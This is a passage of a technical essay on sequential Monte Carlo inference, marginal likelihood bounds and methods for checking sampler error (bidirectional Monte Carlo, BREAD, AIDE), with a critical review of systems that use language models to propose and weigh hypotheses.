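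In a closely related test in the 2022 paper, Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka compared two ways of clustering data when the number of clusters is unknown. Their SMC baseline added records one at a time, placing each in an existing cluster or a new one, and revisited earlier placements every 20 steps. The alternative was importance sampling with a more elaborate proposal, which started with every record in its own cluster and repeatedly chose at random whether to merge two clusters or stop, favouring merges that fit well. Summing the probabilities of all the merge orders that lead to a given clustering is infeasible, since even ten records can merge into one cluster in about 2.6 billion orders. Instead, a backward program sampled a possible order, choosing only merges consistent with the final clusters. The table gives the average logarithm of the marginal likelihood estimate.

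| Data | SMC, one record at a time | Importance sampling with merging proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic numbers | −125.09 ± 0.38 | −125.97 ± 1.62 |
| Speeds of galaxies | −426.20 ± 1.26 | −423.03 ± 0.94 |
| 1,000 strings from Medicare records, with typos | −40,239 ± 1,532 | −13,851.0 ± 0.01 |

On the Medicare strings, the merging proposal found the true clusters and identified every typo. The SMC baseline missed these clusters and had to assume many unlikely typos to explain the data. Its proposals did take the new record into account, but placing records one at a time commits a particle to early decisions that are hard to reverse. The merging proposal instead compares all pairs of clusters before each merge, which takes more computation per step. It was not better on the synthetic numbers, where its average was slightly lower than that of SMC and its estimates varied about four times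 as much.

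## Estimating the error of the inference itself

On the strings from Medicare records, the merging proposal's average log estimate was about 26,000 higher than ordinary SMC's. The difference shows which method did better, but not how close the better one came to the exact marginal likelihood. An AI "that knows how well it's working", as an MIT News headline put it, would also have to estimate that distance.

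### What the log estimate measures

Suppose the software draws one hypothesis h from a proposal q. Its weight is the prior times the likelihood, divided by q(h). By Bayes' rule, the prior times the likelihood equals P(D) × P(h | D), so the logarithm of the weight is

ln w(h) = ln P(D) − ln [q(h) / P(h | D)].

The average of the last term over draws from q is, by definition, the KL divergence from the proposal to the posterior. Therefore

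average of ln w = ln P(D) − KL(q ‖ posterior).

The average log weight equals the log marginal likelihood minus the proposal's error. That error is a KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the average log weight is never above the log marginal likelihood. The table shows this for rules A, B and C, which got 10, 9 and 7 of ten labels right and had equal prior probability. The exact log marginal likelihood for the three rules together is −1.56.

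| Proposal's probabilities for A, B and C | Average weight | Average log weight | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (the prior) | 0.210 | −4.44 | 2.88 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.210 | −2.15 | 0.59 |
| 0.950, 0.050, 0.0001 (the posterior) | 0.210 | −1.56 | 0 |

All three proposals have the correct average weight, and only the average log weight distinguishes them.

For a given model and data set, ln P(D) is fixed, so if a new proposal raises the average log estimate by 10 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), the lower bound is 10 nats tighter. The remaining error could still be 1 nat or 1,000, and nobody can tell which without knowing the exact value of ln P(D). Across different models or data sets, a higher average doesn't even show that the bound is tighter, because ln P(D) changes too.

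SMC makes many random choices before it outputs a hypothesis, and its log estimate falls short by a divergence that covers all of them. In *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) point out that ignoring the internal choices can't increase the divergence, so the shortfall is at least as large as the divergence of the final hypothesis from the posterior. Their argument covers SMC with one particle, and the derivation in *AIDE* extends it to many. Knowing the shortfall would give an upper bound on the sampler's error.

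When a proposal relies on a backward program, as in SMCP3, errors in that program's guesses add to the shortfall. Lew and colleagues show that, for importance sampling with such a proposal, the added shortfall equals the average KL divergence between the distributions of the forward program's actual choices and the backward program's guesses.

Large overestimates of the marginal likelihood are rare because the estimate is never negative and is correct on average. The probability that it is at least k times the exact value is at most 1/k, so the log estimate has less than a 0.7% chance of being more than 5 nats too high. No similar bound applies to underestimates.

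### An upper bound from simulated data

Grosse and colleagues expected good upper bounds to be harder to get than good lower bounds, because an upper bound requires evidence that no hypotheses that explain the data well have been missed, while a lower bound only requires finding some of them. Their method, bidirectional Monte Carlo, avoids this difficulty by using data for which the researcher already has one exact draw from the posterior.

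The researcher draws a hypothesis from the prior and simulates data from it. The resulting pair has the same joint distribution as if the data had been drawn first and the hypothesis then drawn from the posterior. The hypothesis that generated the data is therefore an exact posterior draw, obtained without a search. Running SMC on the simulated data without access to this hypothesis gives the lower bound.

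For the upper bound, the software runs the same steps backwards. It starts from the exact draw with all the data and removes one observation at a time, revising the hypothesis as it goes, until only the prior is left. The reciprocals of the weights then average to 1/P(D). By the same reasoning as before, the resulting log estimate is too high on average and rarely much too low.

The simplest reverse run has one step, which computes the weight of a posterior draw. In the three-rule example, the average log weight of posterior draws is −0.66 if the proposal is the prior and −1.43 if it is the 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 mix. The exact value of −1.56 therefore lies between −4.44 and −0.66 with the first proposal and between −2.15 and −1.43 with the second. Splitting the run into many small steps usually brings the bounds much closer together.

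Grosse and colleagues tested this on three models with simulated data sets of 50 points in 25 dimensions. One model groups the points into clusters, one approximates the data by the product of two smaller tables, and one gives each point a set of hidden yes-or-no attributes. They ran annealed importance sampling in both directions. This method resembles SMC with one particle, but gradually increases the influence of all the data. With enough steps, the bounds agreed to within 1 nat for every model. They then treated their midpoint as the correct answer and measured the typical (root-mean-square) error of faster runs.

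| Model | SMC with one particle | Annealed importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 4.6 nats in 9.7 seconds | 7.0 nats in 37.8 seconds |
| Product of two tables | Never below 10 nats in up to 20 minutes | 8.6 nats in 1.6 seconds |
| Hidden attributes | 11.9 nats in 20.5 minutes, 4.7 in 69 minutes | 7.5 nats in 16.5 minutes |

The researchers wanted errors below about 10 nats because fitting the wrong model to a data set lowered the log marginal likelihood by 5.7 to 69.1 nats. SMC was fastest on one model and failed on another, so good performance on one kind of problem is weak evidence of good performance on another. Combining 25 runs improved estimates that were already accurate but made little difference to bad ones.

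Agreement between different algorithms is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Grosse and colleagues report the statistician Iain Murray's observation that very different methods can give nearly the same value with high confidence and all be far from the truth.

The method's main limitation is that it needs an exact posterior draw. With real data, nobody knows which hypothesis generated the data, and Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get an accurate upper bound.

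### Carrying the result over to real data

Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) proposed a procedure called Bounding Divergences with Reverse Annealing (BREAD) in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*. They first showed that the gap between the upper and lower bounds limits both the error in the marginal likelihood and, on average, the sum of two KL divergences, one from the sampler's output to the posterior and one from the posterior to the output. The first divergence is large when the sampler often outputs hypotheses that are improbable under the posterior, and the second is large when it too rarely outputs hypotheses that are probable under the posterior.

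In the example with three rules, the gap for the prior is 4.44 − 0.66 = 3.78 nats, which is exactly the sum of the two divergences, 2.88 and 0.90. With many steps, the gap can exceed the sum because it also includes differences between the forward and reverse runs along the way. To measure the excess, the researchers used a grid of 49 hypotheses, small enough to compute everything exactly. When a few separate groups of hypotheses held most of the probability, the bound was fairly tight: 2.31 for an actual divergence of 1.84 in one case, and 1.18 for 1.09 in another. For an easy posterior, the bound was more than ten times too high, but a user who saw 0.07 instead of 0.005 would still conclude that the sampler works well.

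To apply this to real data, BREAD makes simulated data that resemble them:

1. Run the sampler on the real data to estimate the model's general settings, such as the amount of noise.
2. Simulate a new data set with those settings.
3. Compute both bounds on the simulated data.
4. Run the forward sampler with increasing numbers of steps on both data sets and compare how the log estimates level off.

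The last step checks whether the real data are about as hard for the sampler as the simulated data. In a test with a linear regression on NHEFS, a real health dataset, the two curves levelled off at different heights but at about the same rate. The researchers concluded that the bounds from the simulated data were informative about the real data. They call this check heuristic and would have preferred a stronger one.

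The difference in height between the curves for real and simulated data is a serious weakness, because different data sets have different marginal likelihoods and their curves should level off at different heights even if the sampler works perfectly. If the sampler misses an important explanation of the real data, the curve for the real data levels off too low, but nobody knows how high it should have been. Simulated data also come from the model, so they can't reproduce difficulties that arise because the model is wrong.

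BREAD can, however, expose programming errors. In WebPPL, a language for probabilistic programs, the reverse estimates were once well below the forward ones, which should almost never happen. The researchers traced this to a bug in how WebPPL sampled from a common probability distribution.

### Comparing with a trusted algorithm

Researchers can also handle real data by replacing the exact posterior draw with draws from a slow algorithm they trust, called the reference. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, in *Measuring the non-asymptotic convergence of sequential Monte Carlo samplers using probabilistic programming*, do this for SMC with many particles, resampling and revision. They state that the bound is then valid only if the reference is accurate enough.

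In an example by Grosse, Ancha and Roy, an inaccurate reference gives such a measure the wrong sign. An explanation has a posterior probability of 0.9, but the sampler assigns it 0.5 and the reference assigns it 0.1. The measure comes out at −0.88, although the actual sum of the two divergences is +0.88 and no divergence can be negative.

*AIDE*, a 2017 paper by Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, avoids this problem by comparing the two algorithms with each other instead of scoring both against the model. If q_s(h) and q_r(h) are the probabilities that the sampler and the reference output h, the quantity of interest is

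average of ln [q_r(h) / q_s(h)] over outputs of the reference + average of ln [q_s(h) / q_r(h)] over outputs of the sampler.

Computing q_s(h) exactly would require summing the probabilities of every way an SMC run could reach h. *AIDE* instead reconstructs a possible run and estimates q_s(h) from its weights. It sets one particle's final value to h, draws that particle's history backwards with the backward kernels, and then runs the other particles forwards with that history fixed. Errors in the reconstruction raise the estimate of the inference error on average, so it remains an upper bound, and averaging over more reconstructions tightens the bound.

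The researchers tested *AIDE* on a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes over time and produces the observations. The exact posterior is computable for this model, so they could compare the estimates they got using exact draws as the reference with those they got using their best SMC algorithm. The two sets of estimates were nearly identical. In a clustering test, they compared *AIDE* with a common check based only on the average number of clusters. A sampler that drew from the prior appeared accurate by that check, but *AIDE* clearly showed that it was not.

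Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka argue that a faster algorithm is useful even when a trusted reference exists, because the reference may take too long for everyday use. An engineer could use the reference once to find out how few particles a robot needs, and then run the faster version. The two researchers doubt that nearly exact inference is feasible for most interesting models, so the reference itself may not deserve trust. They suggest testing it on simulated data first. The method is also impractical for ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo, which revises a single hypothesis many times, because reconstructing its runs is too inaccurate.

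### An explanation that the sampler never reaches

In the sound-making machine example, "the cube sets it off" and "the ball sets it off" fit equally well. If each explanation has a prior of 0.5 and a likelihood of 0.6, the marginal likelihood is 0.6, its logarithm is −0.51, and each explanation has a posterior of 0.5.

Suppose the sampler's proposal produces the cube explanation almost every time and the ball explanation once in a billion draws. A run with 1,000 particles will almost certainly contain only the cube explanation.

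| Quantity | What the run gives | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each particle | 0.30 | |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 of 1,000 | |
| Log marginal likelihood | −1.20 | −0.51 |
| Probability that the cube sets it off | 1 | 0.5 |

The weights are uniform, so the effective sample size is at its maximum. The log estimate is too low by ln 2 (0.69 nats), but nothing in the run indicates this. A hundred more runs would almost certainly give the same numbers and make the estimate look extremely precise.

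The guarantees of importance sampling still hold because the proposal can reach both explanations, so the marginal likelihood estimate is correct on average. A draw that produces the ball has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 10⁻⁹, or 300 million, which contributes the missing 0.3 to the average, but only about one run in a million includes such a draw.

A shortfall of 0.69 nats is small for model comparison, where Grosse and colleagues accepted errors of up to 10 nats. If a sampler misses explanations with a combined posterior probability of m and samples the rest perfectly, its estimate falls short by −ln(1 − m). The shortfall is 0.11 nats if it misses 10% of the probability and 4.6 nats if it misses 99%. An estimate can therefore be accurate enough to choose between models even if the sampler missed nearly every plausible explanation.

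Bidirectional Monte Carlo can detect the problem with only some simulated data sets. If the ball generated the data, the reverse run starts from the ball and gives a log estimate of 19.5, far above the forward estimate of −1.20. If the cube generated them, both runs give −1.20, so the bounds match even though the value is too low. With ten independent simulated data sets, the chance that the cube generated all of them is about one in a thousand.

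On real data, detecting that a sampler has missed part of the posterior depends on the reference it is compared with. *AIDE* reports an experiment in which the posterior had two peaks and the proposal covered only one. The log marginal likelihood estimates suggested that the sampler had nearly converged, but a comparison with an accurate reference revealed the missing peak. If the reference had missed the same peak, the measured divergence would have been close to zero. Starting several runs from different hypotheses may help, but only if at least one starts near the missing peak.

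### From a good estimate to a good explanation

Inferring the quality of a sampler's explanation from the sampler's own estimates takes several steps, and each step requires something the sampler can't supply.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The weights are even and repeated runs agree, so the particles represent the posterior | Proposals that in practice reach every explanation with substantial posterior probability |
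| The upper and lower bounds nearly meet, so the particles represent the posterior | Exact posterior draws, usually from several simulated data sets |
| The sampler works on simulated data, so it works on the real data | A model close to the process that produced the real data |
| The sampler agrees with a slower algorithm, so its particles represent the posterior | A trusted reference that doesn't miss the same explanations |
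| An explanation has a posterior of 0.9, so explanations like it are right nine times in ten | A correct model, including the prior and the assumed rate of errors |
| The explanation is the most probable one, so it is a good one | At least one good explanation among the hypotheses |

The MIT News claim is true in a relative sense. SMCP3's log estimates can show that one proposal works better than another on the same problem, and proposals that use the data are more likely to reach good explanations. But the estimates are lower bounds, so they can't show how much the sampler has missed. Even a perfect measure of the sampler's error would give only its distance from the posterior, leaving the last two steps in the table unresolved.

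### When a posterior is calibrated

An exact posterior is calibrated on average if hypotheses are true as often as the prior implies and the data follow the likelihood. Among cases with the same data, the share in which a hypothesis is true then equals its posterior probability.

Researchers can also test a sampler by simulating many data sets from the model, running the sampler on each and checking how often its explanations are right. The sampler that always answers "the cube" with a probability of 1 would be right only half the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a sampler that ignores the data and returns the prior would pass. The bounds reveal this failure, with a gap of 3.78 nats in the three-rule example.

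This average is over the prior, so a wrong prior can make the posterior miscalibrated. Suppose rule A has a prior of 0.9 and rule B has 0.1, and one label that distinguishes them has a 5% chance of being wrong. A label favouring A raises A's posterior to 0.994, and a label favouring B raises B's to 0.68. If each rule is actually true half the time, the favoured rule is right in 95% of cases either way, so the posterior is overconfident in A and underconfident in B.

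Other wrong assumptions can cause larger errors. In the next table, the model always assumes that two rules are equally likely and that each label independently has a 5% chance of being a mistake.

| What actually happens | Posterior of the favoured rule | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| One label, as the model assumes | 0.95 | 95% |
| One label, with slips 20% of the time | 0.95 | 80% |
| Ten labels, nine of them copied from the first | Almost exactly 1 | 95% |
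| One label, and neither rule is true | 0.95 | Never |

The inference is exact in every row, so measuring the sampler's error would not reveal a problem. Copied labels are especially misleading because they look like strong evidence. The model treats ten copies as ten independent observations and computes odds of about six trillion to one, when the correct odds are 19 to 1.

More data don't necessarily help. As independent observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produces the data, even if that divergence is large. If the earlier rules that got 6 and 5 of ten labels right kept up those rates for a hundred cases, the odds in favour of the better one would be about six trillion to one, up from 19 to one, but it would still get only 60% of labels right.

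## Language models as proposers in sequential Monte Carlo

SMC can only find explanations that its proposal generates, and a language model is an obvious choice of proposal for explanations written in English. Its training text contains so many descriptions of patterns that a few of its guesses can be as useful as thousands of random ones. It is less reliable at judging those guesses, as GPT-4's trouble with applying its own rules showed. Several research groups therefore use a language model to suggest and revise hypotheses, and a separate calculation to weigh them against the data.

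In principle, the weights let an unreliable proposer contribute to a reliable posterior by correcting for how it chooses hypotheses. But they depend on the probability that the proposer would generate each hypothesis, which is hard to get from a language model. Existing systems differ mostly in how they handle this problem.

### Rules for scenes of blocks

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* applies this division of labour to Zendo, a game about a hidden rule for scenes of coloured blocks, such as "all are the same size". The player sees one scene that follows the rule, builds seven more and learns whether each follows it, and then classifies eight test scenes. The paper's system, LLM-SMC-S, keeps a small set of rules in English as its particles:

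1. GPT-4 Turbo lists possible rules for the first scene.
2. After each new scene, a program finds the rules that fit the results worst, and GPT-4 Turbo suggests revisions of them. Rules that fit well stay as they are.
3. The program puts the old rules and the revisions into one pool and draws new particles from it, giving every rule in the pool the same chance.
4. GPT-3.5 translates each rule into code, and running the code on all the scenes so far gives the likelihood.
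5. The program weights the particles and resamples them.

In one run, the particle "There must be a blue block" survived several rounds because it was short and the prior favours short rules. Then a scene in which a blue block touched a green one turned out to break the hidden rule, and GPT-4 Turbo revised the particle to "there must be a blue block touching a red block".

Drawing from a pool means that nobody has to know how likely GPT-4 Turbo was to write a given sentence. The proposal probability q is simply 1 divided by the size of the pool. With γ for prior times likelihood before the latest result and γ′ for the same product after it, the weight of a new particle h′ is

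w′ = [1 / q(h′)] × (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ × γ′(h′) × r(hᵢ | h′) / γ(hᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n old particles and r is the backward kernel, the guess at which old rule h′ came from. The researchers make r uniform over all strings up to a maximum length. Since q and r are both constant, everything except γ′(h′) is the same for every particle. After normalisation, each weight is therefore proportional to the rule's prior times its likelihood on all the results so far, which is Bayes' rule applied to the pool.

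The paper also proves that if the old weights are correct on average, so are the new ones. The proof assumes that q is above zero for every rule with a positive posterior, but a rule outside the pool has a q of zero. In practice, the marginal likelihood estimate is therefore too low on average. Even without this bias, the estimate would be almost useless, because r spreads its probability over a vast number of strings, nearly all gibberish that no particle will ever hold, which makes the unnormalised weights tiny. Normalising removes this constant factor, so the ranking of the rules in the pool is unaffected. But the system is left without a usable marginal likelihood estimate, which could have helped check whether any of its rules fit well.

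On Zendo, the best version scored 6.55 out of 8. A method that processed all the results at once and then refined its best rule scored 6.18, people scored 5.26, and a language model playing alone scored 4.60. The researchers also made 20 puzzles about the sound-making machine. LLM-SMC-S classified every combination of objects correctly in seven of them, and the refinement method did so in three. This difference could easily be due to chance.

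The Zendo score adds up the probabilities that a system gives to the correct labels. This is equivalent to scoring by absolute error, |p − y|, which rewards exaggerated confidence. Versions that allow for exceptions to a rule give less extreme probabilities, so their lower score of 5.35 may partly reflect the scoring rather than worse rules. On the sound-machine puzzles, the version with exceptions gave the correct labels an average probability of 0.72, compared with 0.92 for the version without, but its AUROC was slightly higher (0.90 versus 0.87).

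### Choosing the next experiment

LLM-SMC-S also chooses which scene to build next, picking the one with the highest expected information gain. This is the average KL divergence between the posterior after the result and the posterior before it. If the rules have no exceptions, it equals the entropy of the predicted result. For example, if three rules have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a scene that satisfies only the first rule has a 50% chance of a positive result and an expected gain of 0.69 nats. A scene that satisfies only the third has an expected gain of 0.50 nats, and a scene that satisfies all three has an expected gain of 0.

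A language model can take part by choosing the scene outright or by suggesting candidates for the calculation to rank. Choosing outright went badly. When the model looked at the current rules and picked a scene itself, the Zendo score was 4.72, compared with 5.84 for scenes from a hand-written random generator and 6.55 for the full method. Suggesting candidates made no difference:

| Candidate scenes per round | Random generator | Language model |
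|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.84 | 5.73 |
| 5 | 6.23 | 6.19 |
| 10 | 6.55 | 6.55 |

The improvement came from ranking more candidates, whatever their source. GPT-4 Turbo was good at revising rules but no better than chance at finding informative tests for them, which is consistent with other models' habit of testing cases that fit their current guess. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better. The calculation is also limited, because it assigns no value to a scene on which all the current rules agree, although an unexpected result there would refute them all.

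### Sentences paired with programs

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, September 2026) extends LLM-SMC-S to other kinds of learning. Each hypothesis is now an English sentence paired with a Python program that does what the sentence describes. The prior depends on the sentence's length, and the likelihood depends on the program's output. The method uses both because sentences are easy to generate and revise, while programs make definite predictions that a computer can check.

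Their hardest test uses 250 list functions, such as removing certain numbers from a list, which people had learned from a series of examples in an earlier experiment. The leading model of how people learn such functions searched a specially designed programming language and considered up to 500,000 programs after each example. The new system used only five proposals from GPT-4, and it predicted which functions people find easy or hard much better than the older model did. For the 100 easier functions, the researchers also compared learning curves, which show how accuracy changes from example to example. The new system's curve was closest to people's for 70 of these functions. The other 30 were split about equally between the older model and a version of the new system that processed all the examples at once.

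The counts of five and 500,000 are not directly comparable, however, because each GPT-4 proposal takes far more computation than one small program and draws on human writing that may discuss similar functions. Comparing them shows how well GPT-4 directs the search, but reveals little about the total computation used.

In the second task, people see numbers that belong to a hidden category and judge which other numbers belong. If they see 30, 31 and 33 first, they tend to settle on something like "numbers around 30" and keep to it after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and disregard the 31. The system shows the same order effect. With 20 particles instead of 70, it also behaves like people who have to memorise other numbers at the same time.

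An exact Bayesian reasoner would not show this effect, because both sequences contain the same seven numbers and a product of likelihoods doesn't depend on their order. The system depends on order because its few particles concentrate on early explanations and lose the alternatives. Piriyakulkij and colleagues want to model human learning, so this error counts as a success for them, but it is a problem for a user who wants a trustworthy posterior.

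Matching people is also a different goal from calibration elsewhere in this work, so a close fit to human behaviour is no evidence that the system's probabilities match how often its rules are right. After generating all the hypotheses for the list functions and number categories, the researchers set the assumed rate of mislabelled examples to the value that best predicted people's answers, not to the actual rate. In Zendo, more computation eventually made the system less like people. The earlier version without exceptions was the most accurate player and by far the worst predictor of individual human answers.

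### The Verbalized Particle Posterior

The Verbalized Particle Posterior (VPP), from July 2026, builds on a method called verbalized machine learning, in which a paragraph of English is the entire predictive model. A language model applies the paragraph to each input to make a prediction. It then receives the errors in a second prompt and tries to write a better paragraph. Each run produces one final paragraph. Because the method accepts every revision, a bad paragraph can replace a good one for the rest of the run.

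Zhang and colleagues instead keep ten paragraphs as particles and use Llama-3-70B-Instruct both to apply and to revise them. At each of 20 steps, the SMC version adds ten new examples to a window of the 40 most recent. It weights each paragraph by how well its predictions match the labels in the window and resamples if the effective sample size (ESS) falls below five. The language model then revises every paragraph, using a low temperature for the better half, which leads to small edits, and a high temperature for the worse half. The final prediction is a weighted average or a weighted vote.

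The researchers tested VPP on seven small synthetic tasks, with 100 training examples and three random seeds each. The table gives mean squared error for the first three tasks, where lower is better, and accuracy for the other four. The "best of five" column shows the best of five runs, selected using the test answers, which a real user would not have.

| Task | One run | Five runs, unweighted | Best of five | VPP with SMC |
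|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8.68 | 4.54 | 5.87 | 2.43 |
| Polynomial | 74.77 | 28.31 | 4.44 | 3.10 |
| Sine curve | 5.02 | 2.58 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Two groups of points | 80.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Two circles | 97.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Is the digit sum even? | 87.2% | 67.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Is there a zero? | 78.3% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |

VPP clearly improves on a single run but takes about 16 times as long. The most striking comparison is on digit sums, where VPP scored 100% and an unweighted vote of five runs scored 67.2%. For every seed, at least one of the five runs had found the correct rule, but the wrong rules usually outvoted it.

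That result is good evidence for weighting but weaker evidence for SMC. A useless rule makes about 20 errors on 40 examples with yes-or-no labels, and each error divides its weight by 19. Weighting the five finished runs by their fit to the training examples would almost certainly have picked the correct rule too, in about a third of the time VPP took. Zhang and colleagues did not include this comparison.

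Three seeds are also very few. A second version of VPP uses the Metropolis-Hastings rule to accept or reject each revision. Its average accuracy on digit sums with ten particles is 90.6%, 97.2% and 75.6% in three separate tables. Nothing in the listed settings explains the differences, so they are probably due to chance. Accepting every revision, which removes one of the method's main components, lowered accuracy on this task from 97.2% to 75.0%, about as much as the largest difference between the tables.

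### Why VPP's weights are not exact

The weights leave out both the prior and the proposal probability. Zhang and colleagues treat the language model's distribution over text as the prior and say that evaluating it is intractable. That claim seems too strong. The probability of an exact string that the model writes without reasoning first is a product of token probabilities, which are available for Llama-3-70B-Instruct because it is an open model. The main obstacle is that they treat the model as a black box, which allows the method to work with commercial models too.

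Leaving out the prior and the proposal probability counts the data twice, because the language model receives training examples before it writes its first hypotheses and errors before every revision. The omission would be harmless if the hypotheses were drawn from the prior, since the two terms would cancel and leave the likelihood. Suppose rules A and B are equally likely beforehand and the data favour A by 19 to 1, which gives A a posterior of 0.95. If the language model, given the data, writes A nine times as often as B, weighting by likelihood alone gives odds of 171 to 1 and a posterior of 0.994.

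The moving window ignores data, which usually makes a posterior too spread out. Once full, the window covers 40 of the 100 training examples. A rule with three errors among the other 60 loses no weight for them, whereas using all the data would divide its weight by 19³, or 6,859. Counting data twice makes a posterior too concentrated, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

The published procedure also revises the hypotheses once more after the last weighting, so the final prediction combines new hypotheses with the old ones' weights. SMC allows this if the revision preserves the posterior, but a language model's rewrite with no acceptance test does not preserve it. In the one polynomial run for which Zhang and colleagues list the effective sample size at each step, it was 1.00 at the end. That triggers resampling, which would leave ten copies of one hypothesis, and the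 prediction would then be an equal average of ten unscored rewrites of it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the weighting a pragmatic scheme, not a formal SMC sampler, and say the Metropolis-Hastings version targets something close to the posterior. The experiments don't measure how close, so this is unknown.

### Unanimous particles

The paper doesn't report expected calibration error, a Brier score or a logarithmic score. Its only measure of uncertainty is the share of test points on which the particles are not unanimous. With SMC, the particles agreed on every test point in the three tasks where accuracy was 100%. A good method would produce this agreement, but the result can't show that unanimity is a reliable signal, because there were no errors on which the particles could have disagreed. The 60 test points for each of three seeds are also closer to three observations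 than to 180, because a correct rule classifies every point correctly.

Resampling can make particles agree whether or not they are right. In one run on the task about zeros, the ESS fell to 1.03 at one step, meaning one hypothesis held almost all the weight. At the next step, the ESS was at its maximum of 10. The surviving rule was correct, but its copies would have agreed just as well if it had been wrong.

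Paraphrases also make a particle set look more varied than it is. At the end of one run on digit sums, nine of ten particles had equal weight, which gives an ESS of 9. The ten particles contained only four different texts, all stating the same rule.

The Metropolis-Hastings version gives every particle an equal vote and never copies one over another, so its disagreements are more informative. On digit sums, the particles disagreed on 29, 30 and 3 of the 60 test points in the three runs, which had accuracies of 90%, 81.7% and 100% respectively, so the runs with more disagreement also had more errors. On the task about zeros, however, the particles disagreed on 14 points in one run that got everything right. Testing calibration would require comparing the size of each majority with how often it is correct, on tasks hard enough to produce errors.

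### Sampling the tokens of one text

SMC can use exact weights when the language model's probabilities are available. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses SMC to write text that meets a constraint, such as having no word longer than five letters. Each particle is an unfinished text, and each step adds a token.

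The usual way to enforce a constraint is to block every token that would immediately break it. This can lead to dead ends. For example, after "The Fed says", a model may write "US infl", which breaks no rule yet but leaves no natural way to continue. The next table uses invented probabilities for two possible openings to show how weights correct for this.

| Opening | Model's probability | Chance that what follows is allowed | Share of texts with blocking alone | Correct share |
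|---|---|---|---|---|
| "infl" | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60% | 3% |
| "it" | 0.4 | 0.50 | 40% | 97% |

The correct share is what one would get by letting the model write freely and discarding every text that broke the constraint. SMC reaches this share by multiplying each particle's weight, at each step, by the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. A particle that starts with "infl" soon has a weight of 0.01 and probably disappears at the next resampling. The average weight is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.206, which is the probability that the unconstrained model would meet the constraint.

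The target is

g(x) = p(x) × Φ(x) / Z,

where p(x) is the model's probability of the text x, Φ(x) is 1 if the text meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and Z makes the probabilities add to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the language model as the prior, Φ as the likelihood and Z as the marginal likelihood. All the usual guarantees of SMC hold.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) adds checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token, such as running an unfinished Python program to see whether it crashes. With ten particles, the method raised accuracy from 21% to 41% on data-science programs, from 53% to 62% on database queries and from 6% to 42% on translating goals into a planning language. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, October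 2026) reports a larger gain for a simpler goal. A 0.5-billion-parameter model had to use a particular grammatical construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", in conversation with a learner. SMC raised its success rate from 58% to 98%, as judged by another language model.

Even when the weights are exact, they describe text that meets the constraint, and that text can still be wrong. A database query can have perfect grammar and real column names but answer the wrong question, as about 38% did when weighted by probability. However, Loula and colleagues found that outputs with higher weights tended to score better. After they combined outputs with the same meaning, the correlation between weight and score was 0.81 for database queries and 0.37 for data-science programs. These correlations are evidence that the weights help distinguish better outputs from worse ones,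 but they don't show that the weights match the probability of being correct.

The same calculation could be used to weight hypotheses. If the text x is a rule and Φ(x) is the probability that the rule gives to the data, then the target g is the posterior over rules, and the weights are exact. None of the three systems for finding rules works this way. A rule's prior would be the probability that the language model writes the sentence stating it, which depends on how people phrase things as well as on how plausible the rule is. Paraphrases would also split a rule's probability, as they split an answer's.

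Reasoning is a bigger obstacle because, if a model thinks before it proposes a rule, the rule's probability is a sum over every chain of thought that could have led to it. Lew and colleagues note that the weights then can't be computed exactly and suggest using unbiased estimates instead, as SMCP3 does for proposals with internal random choices. Those estimates would require a good way to guess the reasoning behind a given rule, as well as token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

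### When a language model supplies the likelihood

Which guarantees survive depends on what the language model does. The last row of the table assumes that everything else is exact.

| Role of the language model | Marginal likelihood estimate | Posterior with more particles |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes tokens with known probabilities | Correct on average | Approaches the exact target |
| Reasons, then proposes, with unbiased estimates of the proposal probability | Correct on average but noisier | Approaches the exact target |
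| Fills a pool of rules that a program scores | Too low on average | Approaches the posterior within the pool |
| Proposes with probabilities that nobody evaluates | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Scores the hypotheses | Correct on average for the model's scores | Approaches a posterior based on the model's scores |

VPP is an example of both the fourth row and the last, because its language model also applies each rule to the examples. The likelihood then measures how well the rule fits the examples when that model applies it. Suppose a correct rule needs arithmetic that the model gets wrong in one case out of ten, so the model makes four errors in 40 examples. An easier rule that is wrong in one case out of 20 leads to only two errors and is rated 361 times as probable. Preferring the easier rule is sensible if the same model will make the future predictions, but it is a mistake if a person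 wants to know which rule is true. Running the rules as code would have avoided that mistake.

Some evidence can't be checked by running code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a shopping assistant that asks a customer questions to work out which product they want. A language model supplies the likelihood, because no short program can compute how well "I have dry hair" fits a particular shampoo. Because the list of products is finite, the assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly, without SMC. It found the right product more often than language models that chose questions without this calculation. Its questions also had a higher information gain, but this is weaker evidence because the gain depends on the assistant's own probabilities.

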